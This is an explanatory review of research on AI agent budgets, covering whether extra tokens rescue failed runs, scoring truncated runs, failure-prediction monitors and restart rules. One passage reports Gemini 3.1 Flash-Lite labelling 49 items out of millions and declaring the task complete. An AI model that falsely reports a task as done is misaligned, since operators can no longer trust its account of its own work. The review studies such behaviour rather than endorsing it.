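| Codex | instructions to persist | 47 | 7 (15%) |
| Codex | instructions to persist, giving up not allowed | 41 | 4 (10%) |

Larger allowances rescued eight of 66 failures, or 12%. Even this may overstate their effect, because each configuration had only one attempt per challenge and nobody reran the failures with the old settings. If agents would have solved 5% of the failed challenges on a second try with the old settings, about three of the eight rescues were due to chance.

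The researchers changed one limit at a time. Some GPT-5 runs that no longer hit the cap on rounds ran out of money instead, so raising both limits together might have rescued more of them.

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. On the harder set of challenges, agents worked out the program's control flow as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but they recognised its core algorithm in only 46% of failed runs, compared with 76% of successful ones. An agent that doesn't recognise the algorithm can spend another $2 rereading the same code, so most of the failed runs look like policy failures.

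Some tasks are also designed so that extra budget stops helping after a certain point. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research questions that build on one another and require figures and tables from several papers. When the last question depends on earlier evidence, the harness turns off every tool, and the agent has to answer from what it has already collected. If it never opened the right table, a larger allowance of tool calls at that point won't let it do so.

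### Runs allowed to go past the cap

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) removed the token cap from runs that had hit it. Their agents had to label millions of items, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens (output tokens counted double and cached tokens a tenth). Asking a language model about every item would have far exceeded that budget, so the agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small classifier. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the cap, and in eight of these the agent had not delivered the required results.

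The researchers repeated all 21 runs from the start, telling the agents about the same budget but no longer stopping them when it ran out. A few scores rose a lot. On a task of detecting machine-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.71 to 0.93. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on extracting product attributes. But on judging search results, the same model still scored only about half as high as when it was asked about items one by one.

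Substituting the 21 reruns made little difference overall. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs fell clearly below the model's score when it answered items individually, and after the substitution, 47 did.

The cap can't explain the other 39 runs, which the agents ended themselves. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file, saw the first 49 lines and overlooked a notice that there were more. It labelled 49 items out of millions and declared the task complete with 4.95 million tokens left.

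The benchmark's scoring helps explain why a few reruns gained so much. The harness reads the answers from one file and replaces missing answers with uninformative ones. An agent that trains a good classifier but runs out of tokens just before applying it gets the same score as one that did nothing. In such a task, the last small part of the budget can raise the score more than all the rest. An agent can avoid this by writing a rough set of answers early and improving it later.

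### Why the limit that ended a run doesn't explain its failure

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses office tasks simple enough for a program to compute the fewest tool calls needed to complete them. This minimum is the cost to go from the start, measured in calls. The harness allows two more calls than the minimum, so every run begins with a slack of two calls, and a third wasted call makes it fail. The harness also stops a run as soon as the run can no longer succeed within the call limit. Researchers can therefore identify effective dead ends with certainty, which they can't do in a real code repository.

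Of 3,725 failures, 477 ended this way. In total, 91.5% ended at some limit of the harness and only 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. The high share reflects how tight the limits were as much as what went wrong, because with so little slack, an agent that picks the wrong tool three times also ends at a limit. It is therefore weaker evidence that agents need larger budgets than it seems.

A label for the first failed step can also be misleading. The automatic grader attributed 849 failures to tool selection. The agent made no tool call in any of them, and in 838 it hit the cap of 1,024 tokens per response. Many of these agents were probably still reasoning about which tool to use.

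To test whether the cap was the cause, Xu and colleagues took the six configurations that hit it most often and ran each with caps of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens at the same time. Showing the agent 128 tools instead of 8 reduced its success rate by 43.7 points with the low cap and by 2.7 points with the high cap. Unlike *Reveree*, this experiment compared fresh runs on the same tasks under both caps, so it is strong evidence that the low cap caused most of the 43.7-point loss.

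The record of a failed run only weakly indicated the cause. A simple classifier used the first unmet requirement and the limit that ended the run to predict which of three added difficulties caused the failure. Its accuracy was 49%, compared with 33% by chance. Counting the agent's tool calls gave 55% accuracy.

Another result shows that a run can exceed its budget even when the budget is large enough for the task. As the shortest solution grew from 2 calls to 6 and then 14, the success rate fell only from 91% to 85%. At 30 calls, no runs succeeded, and 69 of the 80 exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens. In a related test on 30-call tasks, the researchers had a small program make the routine calls instead of the model. Average use fell from about 130,000 tokens to 21,000, and the success rate rose by 97 percentage points within the same budget. The model had been using up its tokens on calls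 that didn't need a model. A larger budget might also have helped, but the researchers didn't vary the budget.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they increased budgets by different amounts. McFadyen and colleagues compared budgets that differed by a factor of ten or more on several benchmarks, while Benkraouda and colleagues went from $3 to $5. If success grows with the logarithm of the budget, as it roughly does on some benchmarks, going from $3 to $5 gives only about a fifth of the gain from a tenfold increase. This may explain some of the low rescue rates in *Reveree*. It is a weaker explanation for Model E, which gained little from a fivefold increase, from 1 million to 5 million tokens.

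The task matters because extra tokens help only if the agent can do something new with them. On a long programming task, it can run the code, read the error and fix the next problem. On HealthBench, the agent answers medical questions without tools, so it gets no new information as it works. All six models stopped improving there within 16,000 tokens.

Feedback can make extra attempts more valuable. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers after the first raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the agent learned whether each one was right and by 9 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success. An agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule that answer out, but it doesn't learn what it failed to understand. In *Reveree*, most failures remained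 even though the harness checks each submitted string.

Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. But model age can't explain the contrast with *Reveree*, because GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 were tested in both studies. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

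Even with the largest budgets, most of the remaining failures ended before reaching the token cap. When agents received feedback, the share of failed runs that used up all their tokens was 39% on Terminal-Bench, 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The harness stopped the others because the agent had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. This rule, which is also a limit, saves tokens on runs that look hopeless, but nobody knows how many of those agents would eventually have tried something else.

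### One longer run or several fresh ones?

Someone with ten million tokens for a task can let one agent use them all or start ten agents with a million each. Fresh runs can escape a wrong idea, while a longer run has more room for repairs. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting and regrouping the same runs, with the total budget set at each benchmark's cap:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs with a tenth of the budget each |
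|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

In this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median. On every benchmark, the ten runs count as a success if any one succeeds. In practice, someone has to pick out the right answer, which is easy when tests can check it and hard for medical advice.

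Splitting a small budget across several runs can do worse than spending it on one. On Terminal-Bench, ten runs did better than one only once the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro the break-even point was at least 23 million. Below those totals, each run was too short to finish. The advantage of fresh runs also shrank with newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long run.

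### How to score a truncated run

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed, 20 end with a wrong answer and 30 hit the budget limit. Counting those 30 as failures gives a success rate of 50%. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 70, or 71%. If their outcomes are treated as unknown, the success rate with a larger budget is between 50% and 80%.

If the limit is part of the task, 50% is the right answer. If the limit exists only to keep the evaluation affordable, the truncated runs are *censored*, meaning observation stopped before the outcome appeared. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Excluding the censored runs is usually the worst choice because they tend to come from the longest and hardest tasks.

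Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, work out how to handle censoring when the aim is to score forecasts. At each step, the agent or some other predictor gives a probability F that the run will succeed. A common rule, the log score, awards ln F if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F) if it fails, so higher scores (closer to zero) are better. For a run that the limit stopped, the score becomes the weighted average

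q · ln F + (1 − q) · ln(1 − F),

where q is the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. This is the prefix value at the point where the run stopped, except that the agent gets more budget.

When q is unknown, the simplest approximation sets it to zero, which amounts to scoring the run as a failure. This can favour the wrong forecast. If q is really 0.2, the two methods rank these forecasts differently:

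| Forecast | Score with q = 0.2 | Score as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.64 | −0.05 |
| 20% | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| 90% | −1.86 | −2.30 |

The accurate forecast of 20% wins under the exact rule, but the overly pessimistic 5% wins when the run counts as a failure.

Raghu and colleagues tried the approximation on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 308 runs, 145 hit the step limit, and these were about three times as long as the runs that finished. On the finished runs alone, the agent's adjusted confidence ratings had an average score of −0.82. Adding the truncated runs as failures raised the average to −0.66. It rose because the forecasts were mostly low, and low forecasts score well on runs that count as failures, not because the agent or its forecasts had improved.

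The exact method has two conditions. The limit must not depend on how soon the task would have been decided, and given everything in the record so far, stopping the run must reveal nothing more about whether it would have succeeded. A fixed step limit can satisfy both conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless violates them. A harness that ends a run after malformed output also violates them, so the researchers excluded another 192 WebShop runs for this reason.

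If every run stops at the same cap, no statistical method can estimate q from those runs, because none of them continues past the cap. Researchers have to resume a sample of the stopped runs. In the example of 100 attempts, if 10% of the resumed runs succeeded, the estimated success rate with a larger budget would be 53%.

### How to set a benchmark's limits

Budgets can vary widely within the same benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro results use caps of 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives each task its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. Setting a limit for each task suits tasks of different lengths better than one cap for all, but time limits favour models that run on faster hardware, since they can process more tokens in the same time.

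Readers of benchmark results often can't tell which limits applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including papers, leaderboards and company announcements. Of these, 69% stated no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns.

A designer can test whether a limit is high enough by checking whether the success curve has flattened by its end. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, judging by the last doubling of the budget, a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. The test is very sensitive, though. One point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling, so two or three extra successes among several hundred runs are enough to make a curve count as rising.

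AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve additional tasks. These budgets need rechecking for each new generation of models, because a budget at which older models have stopped improving may still cut newer ones off during useful work.

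## Can agents or monitors recognise a lost run in time to act?

A lost run keeps using up its budget until something stops it. To act in time, the agent or a monitor has to estimate the chance of success during the run. Shen and colleagues measured that chance by resuming a run hundreds of times, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. A practical method has to work from the record of one unfinished run.

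### Asking the agent

Lin and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own runs. The agent first does a task with no budget limit while the researchers record what it uses at each turn. They then go back to every turn except the last, show the same model the record up to that point and ask how much more the run will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound or answers "impossible". The questions come after the run, so answering them uses none of its budget.

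The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments: Sokoban, questions that need several searches, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. In the first three, an answer of "impossible" counts as correct if the recorded run did not succeed within the cap. A failed run may still have had a fair chance of success at an earlier turn, so this scoring measures how well models predict failure, not whether they can recognise that no repair exists.

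The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Better agents were not reliably better forecasters. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, Gemini judged feasibility best, and GPT-5.2 Instant's cost ranges most often contained the true cost.

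Lin and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, per partial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

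The reported loss in overall success was 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest on the warehouse and SWE-bench tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs ended before any alarm.

The stopping rule can save this much even though the models recognise failure late, because it ends a run at the first "impossible" verdict on any turn, even if the verdict would have changed on the next. The 70% describes the verdicts at only one point in a run.

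For the same reason, the false-alarm rates in the table understate the share of successful runs lost. The rates are measured per partial run, but one false alarm ends a whole run. Suppose ten runs that would succeed have 20 checks each, and four of the runs get one false alarm. Only 2% of the checks are wrong, but the rule stops 40% of the runs.

Training can improve judgements of feasibility. Fine-tuning on Sokoban raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges for the resources needed remained poor, and contained the true amount only 47% of the time even after further reinforcement learning. The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained on one task keeping only 17 to 36% of their reward on another.

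### Showing the agent what is left

An agent that can't see its remaining budget can't adapt to it, as the gridworld experiments showed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a simple remedy on web-search agents. Their Budget Tracker gives the agent brief advice at the start of the run on how to use tools when the budget is large or small. After each tool result, it shows the agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain.

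With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three benchmarks. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The effect of the limit is clearer in a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
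|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |

An agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 was about as accurate as an agent without it and a limit of 100, at roughly two thirds of the cost. When both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker cost more because it used more of its budget.

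Without the tracker, an agent that was allowed 100 searches made only 14 on average. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. The tracker therefore mainly helps keep agents from giving up too soon, rather than from persisting with a lost run. It can't show whether a run is lost, because it doesn't report how much more of the budget the agent needs to finish.

BATS, a fuller method by Liu and colleagues, makes the agent estimate whether its current approach is still worth pursuing. The agent keeps a checklist of steps, including those that failed. When it proposes an answer, a separate check compares the answer with each condition in the question and accepts it if it meets them all. If some conditions remain unconfirmed but the approach looks promising and enough budget is left, the agent continues. If the answer contradicts a condition or the budget is too small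 to investigate further, the agent switches to another approach. A summary of what it has tried then replaces the old history.

BATS raised Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%, and on a Chinese counterpart from 31.5% to 46.0%. The tracker alone reached 14.6% on BrowseComp, and BATS reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check. These results suggest that about half of the BrowseComp gain came from using the leftover budget for new attempts. Extra tool calls alone don't explain the gain, because BATS also beat a majority vote over independent runs at every budget tested.

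### Monitors outside the agent

A monitor is a separate program that follows the run and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The three below use different signals.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to read the task description and the agent's last eight steps. It learned from the outcomes of past runs and from how many of the failing tests each intermediate version of the code had fixed. It gives no warnings for the first 20 steps and stops a run only after several warnings.

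*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor on final results only. The monitor averages the scores of five somewhat larger models, which see the step number and the last three actions with their results. It checks the run every three steps, starting at step 5.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier to predict failure from the agent model's internal activations after each of the first six rounds. This requires access to the model's internals, while the other two monitors need only text and so also work with closed models.

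The table compares the two monitors that read text:

| Monitor and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, strict | 5% (target) | 30.5% | 20.4% of all tokens |
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, loose | 25% (target) | 68.3% | 49.0% of all tokens |
| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% of the cost per success |
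| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | 27.8% | 43.5% | 24.2% of the cost per success |

Only some of these savings come from correctly recognising lost runs, because stopping a run that would have succeeded also saves tokens. At Fail-Fast's loose setting, 41% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Even a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of the tokens at the strict setting and 33.7% at the loose one.

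StopLoss's designers set its threshold on other tasks, aiming for 5% false stops on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 of the 69 that would have failed. Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs are longer there, which gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

*Doomed from the Start* accounts for this accumulation by searching for a combination of six thresholds that keeps the total loss of successful runs below a target. For example, if two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they let between 96% and 98% continue, depending on whether they stop the same runs. With a target of losing at most 10% of successful runs, the method saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of tokens for three small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop. With a target of 5%, it saved between 13.6% and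 45.0%.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate also requires many test runs. If a monitor lets a share ρ of successful runs finish, the chance that it lets all n successful runs in a test finish is ρⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that ρ is at least 99%, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 successful runs with no false stops.

Monitoring itself costs money as well. Liang and colleagues derive a condition for when it pays. Let g be the share of the agents' cost that stopping avoids, m the monitor's own cost as a share of that cost, and r the share of successes it destroys. The cost per success changes by a factor of

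(1 − g + m) / (1 − r),

so the monitor pays only if g is greater than m + r. When Claude Opus 5 watched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study. It avoided 16.0% of the cost and destroyed only 4.3% of the successes, but its own calls came to 44.9% of the original cost. The factor is 1.289 / 0.957 = 1.35, so each success became 35% more expensive.

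A lower cost per success can also come with far fewer solved tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss cut total spending by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. That may be a good trade for someone who can spend the savings on other, similar bugs, but not for someone who needs these particular bugs fixed.

### Does the monitor detect a lost run or a hard task?

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that a monitor can score well without learning anything about the run it watches. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

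In one example, an agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A monitor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run on the first task and 0.9 to every run on the second gets an AUROC of 0.90, because most failures come from the second task. Its ratings don't distinguish successes from failures within either task, so its AUROC among runs on the same task is 0.5.

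The same happens in large datasets, where more than 99.9% of the pairs are runs from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 on one dataset. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs by the same agent on the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. With three Llama models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but with a stronger coding model it stayed at chance. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

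Fail-Fast is partly protected from this objection, because its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task and it waits 20 steps before its first check. But most of what it catches seems predictable from the task and the length of the run. Wang and colleagues tested a version that saw the task description but not the agent's recent steps, though its alarm rule still used the step count. At a target of 10% false alarms, this version caught 35.9% of failing runs, compared with 45.5% for the full monitor.

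The restart results support the same conclusion. At the loose setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. (These counts follow from the rates in the paper.) When the researchers restarted the agent from scratch, it succeeded in 20% of the cases where the stopped run would have failed and 73% of the cases where it would have succeeded. Since a restarted run carries over nothing from the stopped one, this gap must come mostly from differences between the tasks. Still, the 20% shows that some of the runs that would have failed were on tasks the agent could solve.

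StopLoss's test data contain only one run per agent and task, so they can't be used to answer the objection by comparing an agent's runs on the same task. The scores in *Doomed from the Start* are also based on comparisons across tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried similar classifiers on the activations of two coding models. During the first ten turns, the classifiers could barely distinguish runs that would fail from runs of the same task that would succeed. But *Doomed from the Start* tests small models on short games, and weaker agents fail more predictably, so its classifiers may detect something about the run itself.

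Even if this objection is right, giving up on a hard task still saves tokens, but the alarm has a different use. In the data of Shen and colleagues, all eight attempts had the same result on 105 of 150 tasks. On such a task, an alarm that reflects difficulty is a reason to skip the task or use a stronger model, since restarting the same agent would be pointless. The runs that a difficulty detector wrongly stops would also have been rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most valuable.

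Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a shared token budget. With 2 million tokens for 500 coding tasks, choosing tasks by expected success per token solved 162, while giving each task a turn solved 53. In a related test, they added a monitor that could stop runs after five turns. With the monitor, 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks were solved, a difference within the range of chance. To help, the monitor would have needed a within-task score of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million.

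These thresholds apply to an operator who can move tokens between tasks. An operator with only one task has to choose between continuing the current run and starting another.

### The restart rule

Suppose an agent has a budget of B steps and has used t. If it continues, it succeeds with probability V, the prefix value. If it starts again from scratch, it has B − t steps for the whole task. Let R(b) be the probability that a fresh run succeeds within b steps. Both options have the same remaining budget, so restarting gives the better chance of success when

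R(B − t) > V.

Shen and colleagues estimate R as the share of earlier runs on the same task that succeeded within b steps. To allow for errors in the estimates, they restart only when R exceeds V by a margin of 10 percentage points.

Suppose the limit is 100 steps and six of ten earlier runs succeeded, after 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 and 80 steps. In the current run, the agent adopts a wrong idea at step 15, which lowers V to 15%. V then declines slowly.

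| After step | Steps left | Chance if restarted | Chance if continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 60% | 15% |
| 45 | 55 | 40% | 10% |
| 62 | 38 | 20% | 8% |
| 75 | 25 | 0% | 5% |

A restart at step 15 raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points, and a restart at step 62 raises it by 12. By step 75, every earlier successful run had taken more steps than remain, so a restart would give up the remaining 5% chance of success. An alarm at step 75 may be more accurate than one at step 15, but it comes too late for a restart to help.

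R understates the value of an early restart because it counts only one fresh run. If that run also goes wrong early, the agent may have enough steps left to restart again.

The rule shows the difference between a hard task and a lost run. Suppose a monitor correctly gives a run a 95% chance of failure, so V is 5%. Restarting adds 75 percentage points to the chance of success if fresh runs succeed 80% of the time, but only five if they succeed 10% of the time. The monitor's estimate is the same in both cases, so a controller also needs an estimate of R. For a new task with no earlier runs, that estimate has to come from similar tasks or other models.

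Restarting also helps under a token budget, because the new run has a short history and its first calls use far fewer tokens than the old run's next calls would.

### What happened when agents restarted

Shen and colleagues first tested the rule on their measured curves, for the tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Expected success without restarts was 0.44:

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
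|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| When the rule says so | 0.57 |
| At the step with the largest drop in V | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 |
| At the first mistake marked by a model judge | 0.36 to 0.41 |

Restarting every run at step 10 did harm because it also discarded good starts. The model judges failed for two reasons. Some marked mistakes so late that few steps remained for the new run (o3's labels led to a restart after 44 steps on average). The newest judges also tended to mark mistakes in successful runs, which caused needless restarts that each lowered the chance of success by 46 percentage points.

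The comparison is biased towards the measured rules. Shen and colleagues have curves only for failed runs, so they assume that these rules never restart a run that would have succeeded, but they count such restarts against the judges. The 0.57 is what a controller could gain with a nearly exact estimate of V, which no existing monitor provides.

They then actually restarted the agent in the 30 of 47 failed runs where the rule had found a restart point. The agent made eight new attempts for each run, with only the steps that the old run had left. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded. The curves had predicted 45% for restarting and 26% for continuing.

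The real advantage may be somewhat smaller than 13 points. The rule selects steps where V looks low, and some look low only because the continuations were unlucky. It also tends to select tasks where the estimate of R is too high, which is how Shen and colleagues explain the overestimate of 45%. Restarts came at step 7 on average, so the new runs had about 93 of the 100 steps. The experiment therefore supports early restarts but provides little evidence about restarts with half the budget gone. For the smaller agent, which rarely succeeds in only a few steps, restarting by the rule added only about 5 points in the offline test.

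Wang and colleagues studied what a new run should keep from the old one. Written summaries of the old run tended to lead the new one into the same mistakes, so they carried over only the edits to the code. The new run starts with a clean history and the original files, and the agent can inspect the old edits, apply them or ignore them. At the loose setting, they compared this with restarting from scratch:

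| Restart | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Successes lost, of 80 | Net change in solved runs, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| With the old edits on offer | 33 | 7 | +26 |

Restarting from scratch gained almost nothing, because losses from false alarms offset the rescues. Keeping the old edits helped most after false alarms, since many of those runs already contained useful work. The harness lost 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs when it waited for the agent to finish its current series of edits, and 18.8% when it cut the run immediately.

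These restarts had a fresh budget, so they don't test whether a new run would fit within the old run's remaining budget. Token use rose by 44% with the old edits and by 18% without them. In a run with a fixed token limit, the gain would probably be smaller.

### Continue, restart, ask for more or hand in the work

An agent in a run that is probably lost has four options, and each can be a mistake:

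| Choice | When it is a mistake | What the mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The run can't succeed | The rest of the budget, and perhaps work that was already correct |
| Restart | The old run was more likely to succeed | The difference between V and R, and any work not saved |
| Ask for more budget | The agent can't use it | The extra budget and a person's time |
| Hand in partial work | A repair would still have fitted | The success that the agent would have reached |

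Whether to stop a run depends on what a success is worth. Suppose a fixed bug is worth $50 and the rest of the run would cost $2. Continuing is worthwhile if V is above 4%. A harness that stopped at a V of 15%, the threshold for the point of no return, would give up an expected $7.50 to save $2. If the rest of the run cost $20, stopping would be right for any V below 40%. Stopping early therefore makes most sense for expensive runs on tasks of modest value.

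A needless restart usually does less harm than a needless stop, because the new run may also succeed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 73% of the wrongly stopped runs succeeded when restarted from scratch. Restarting loses this advantage late in a run, when R is close to zero.

Asking for more budget and restarting can work better together than either does alone. In the numerical example, the agent has 38 steps left at step 62. Another 50 steps at 10 cents each would raise a fresh run's chance of success from 20% to 60%, which costs $12.50 per additional success. If the agent instead used them to pursue its wrong idea and its chance rose from 8% to 12%, each additional success would cost $125. The agent should therefore say how it would use the extra steps. It also has to ask before the harness stops the run, but the models tested by Lin and colleagues usually noticed trouble only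 near the end.

Submitting the current work is sometimes a better option than it looks. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of a coding agent's run and later tested each version. Among runs that reached a correct version, 38 to 82% did so with the agent's first edit, depending on the model and benchmark. In the main experiments, the median successful run took 35 to 60% of its steps after the first correct version, mostly for testing and reading.

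Some of this checking is necessary because the agent can't see the tests that decide the result. But checking can also do damage, and in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and never repaired it. A harness can reduce this risk by saving each version that passes the agent's own tests. An agent with three steps left can then submit the best saved version instead of a half-finished repair, and a restart no longer destroys the old work.

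Partial work can be useful even if it doesn't complete the task. A list of ruled-out causes may save an hour for the person who takes over, if the agent says the work is unfinished. Writing such a report takes a few steps, so the agent has to reserve them.

When nobody can estimate V or R well, a cap that pauses the run leaves all four options open. A false alarm then only delays the run, unless the delay uses up time that the repair needed.
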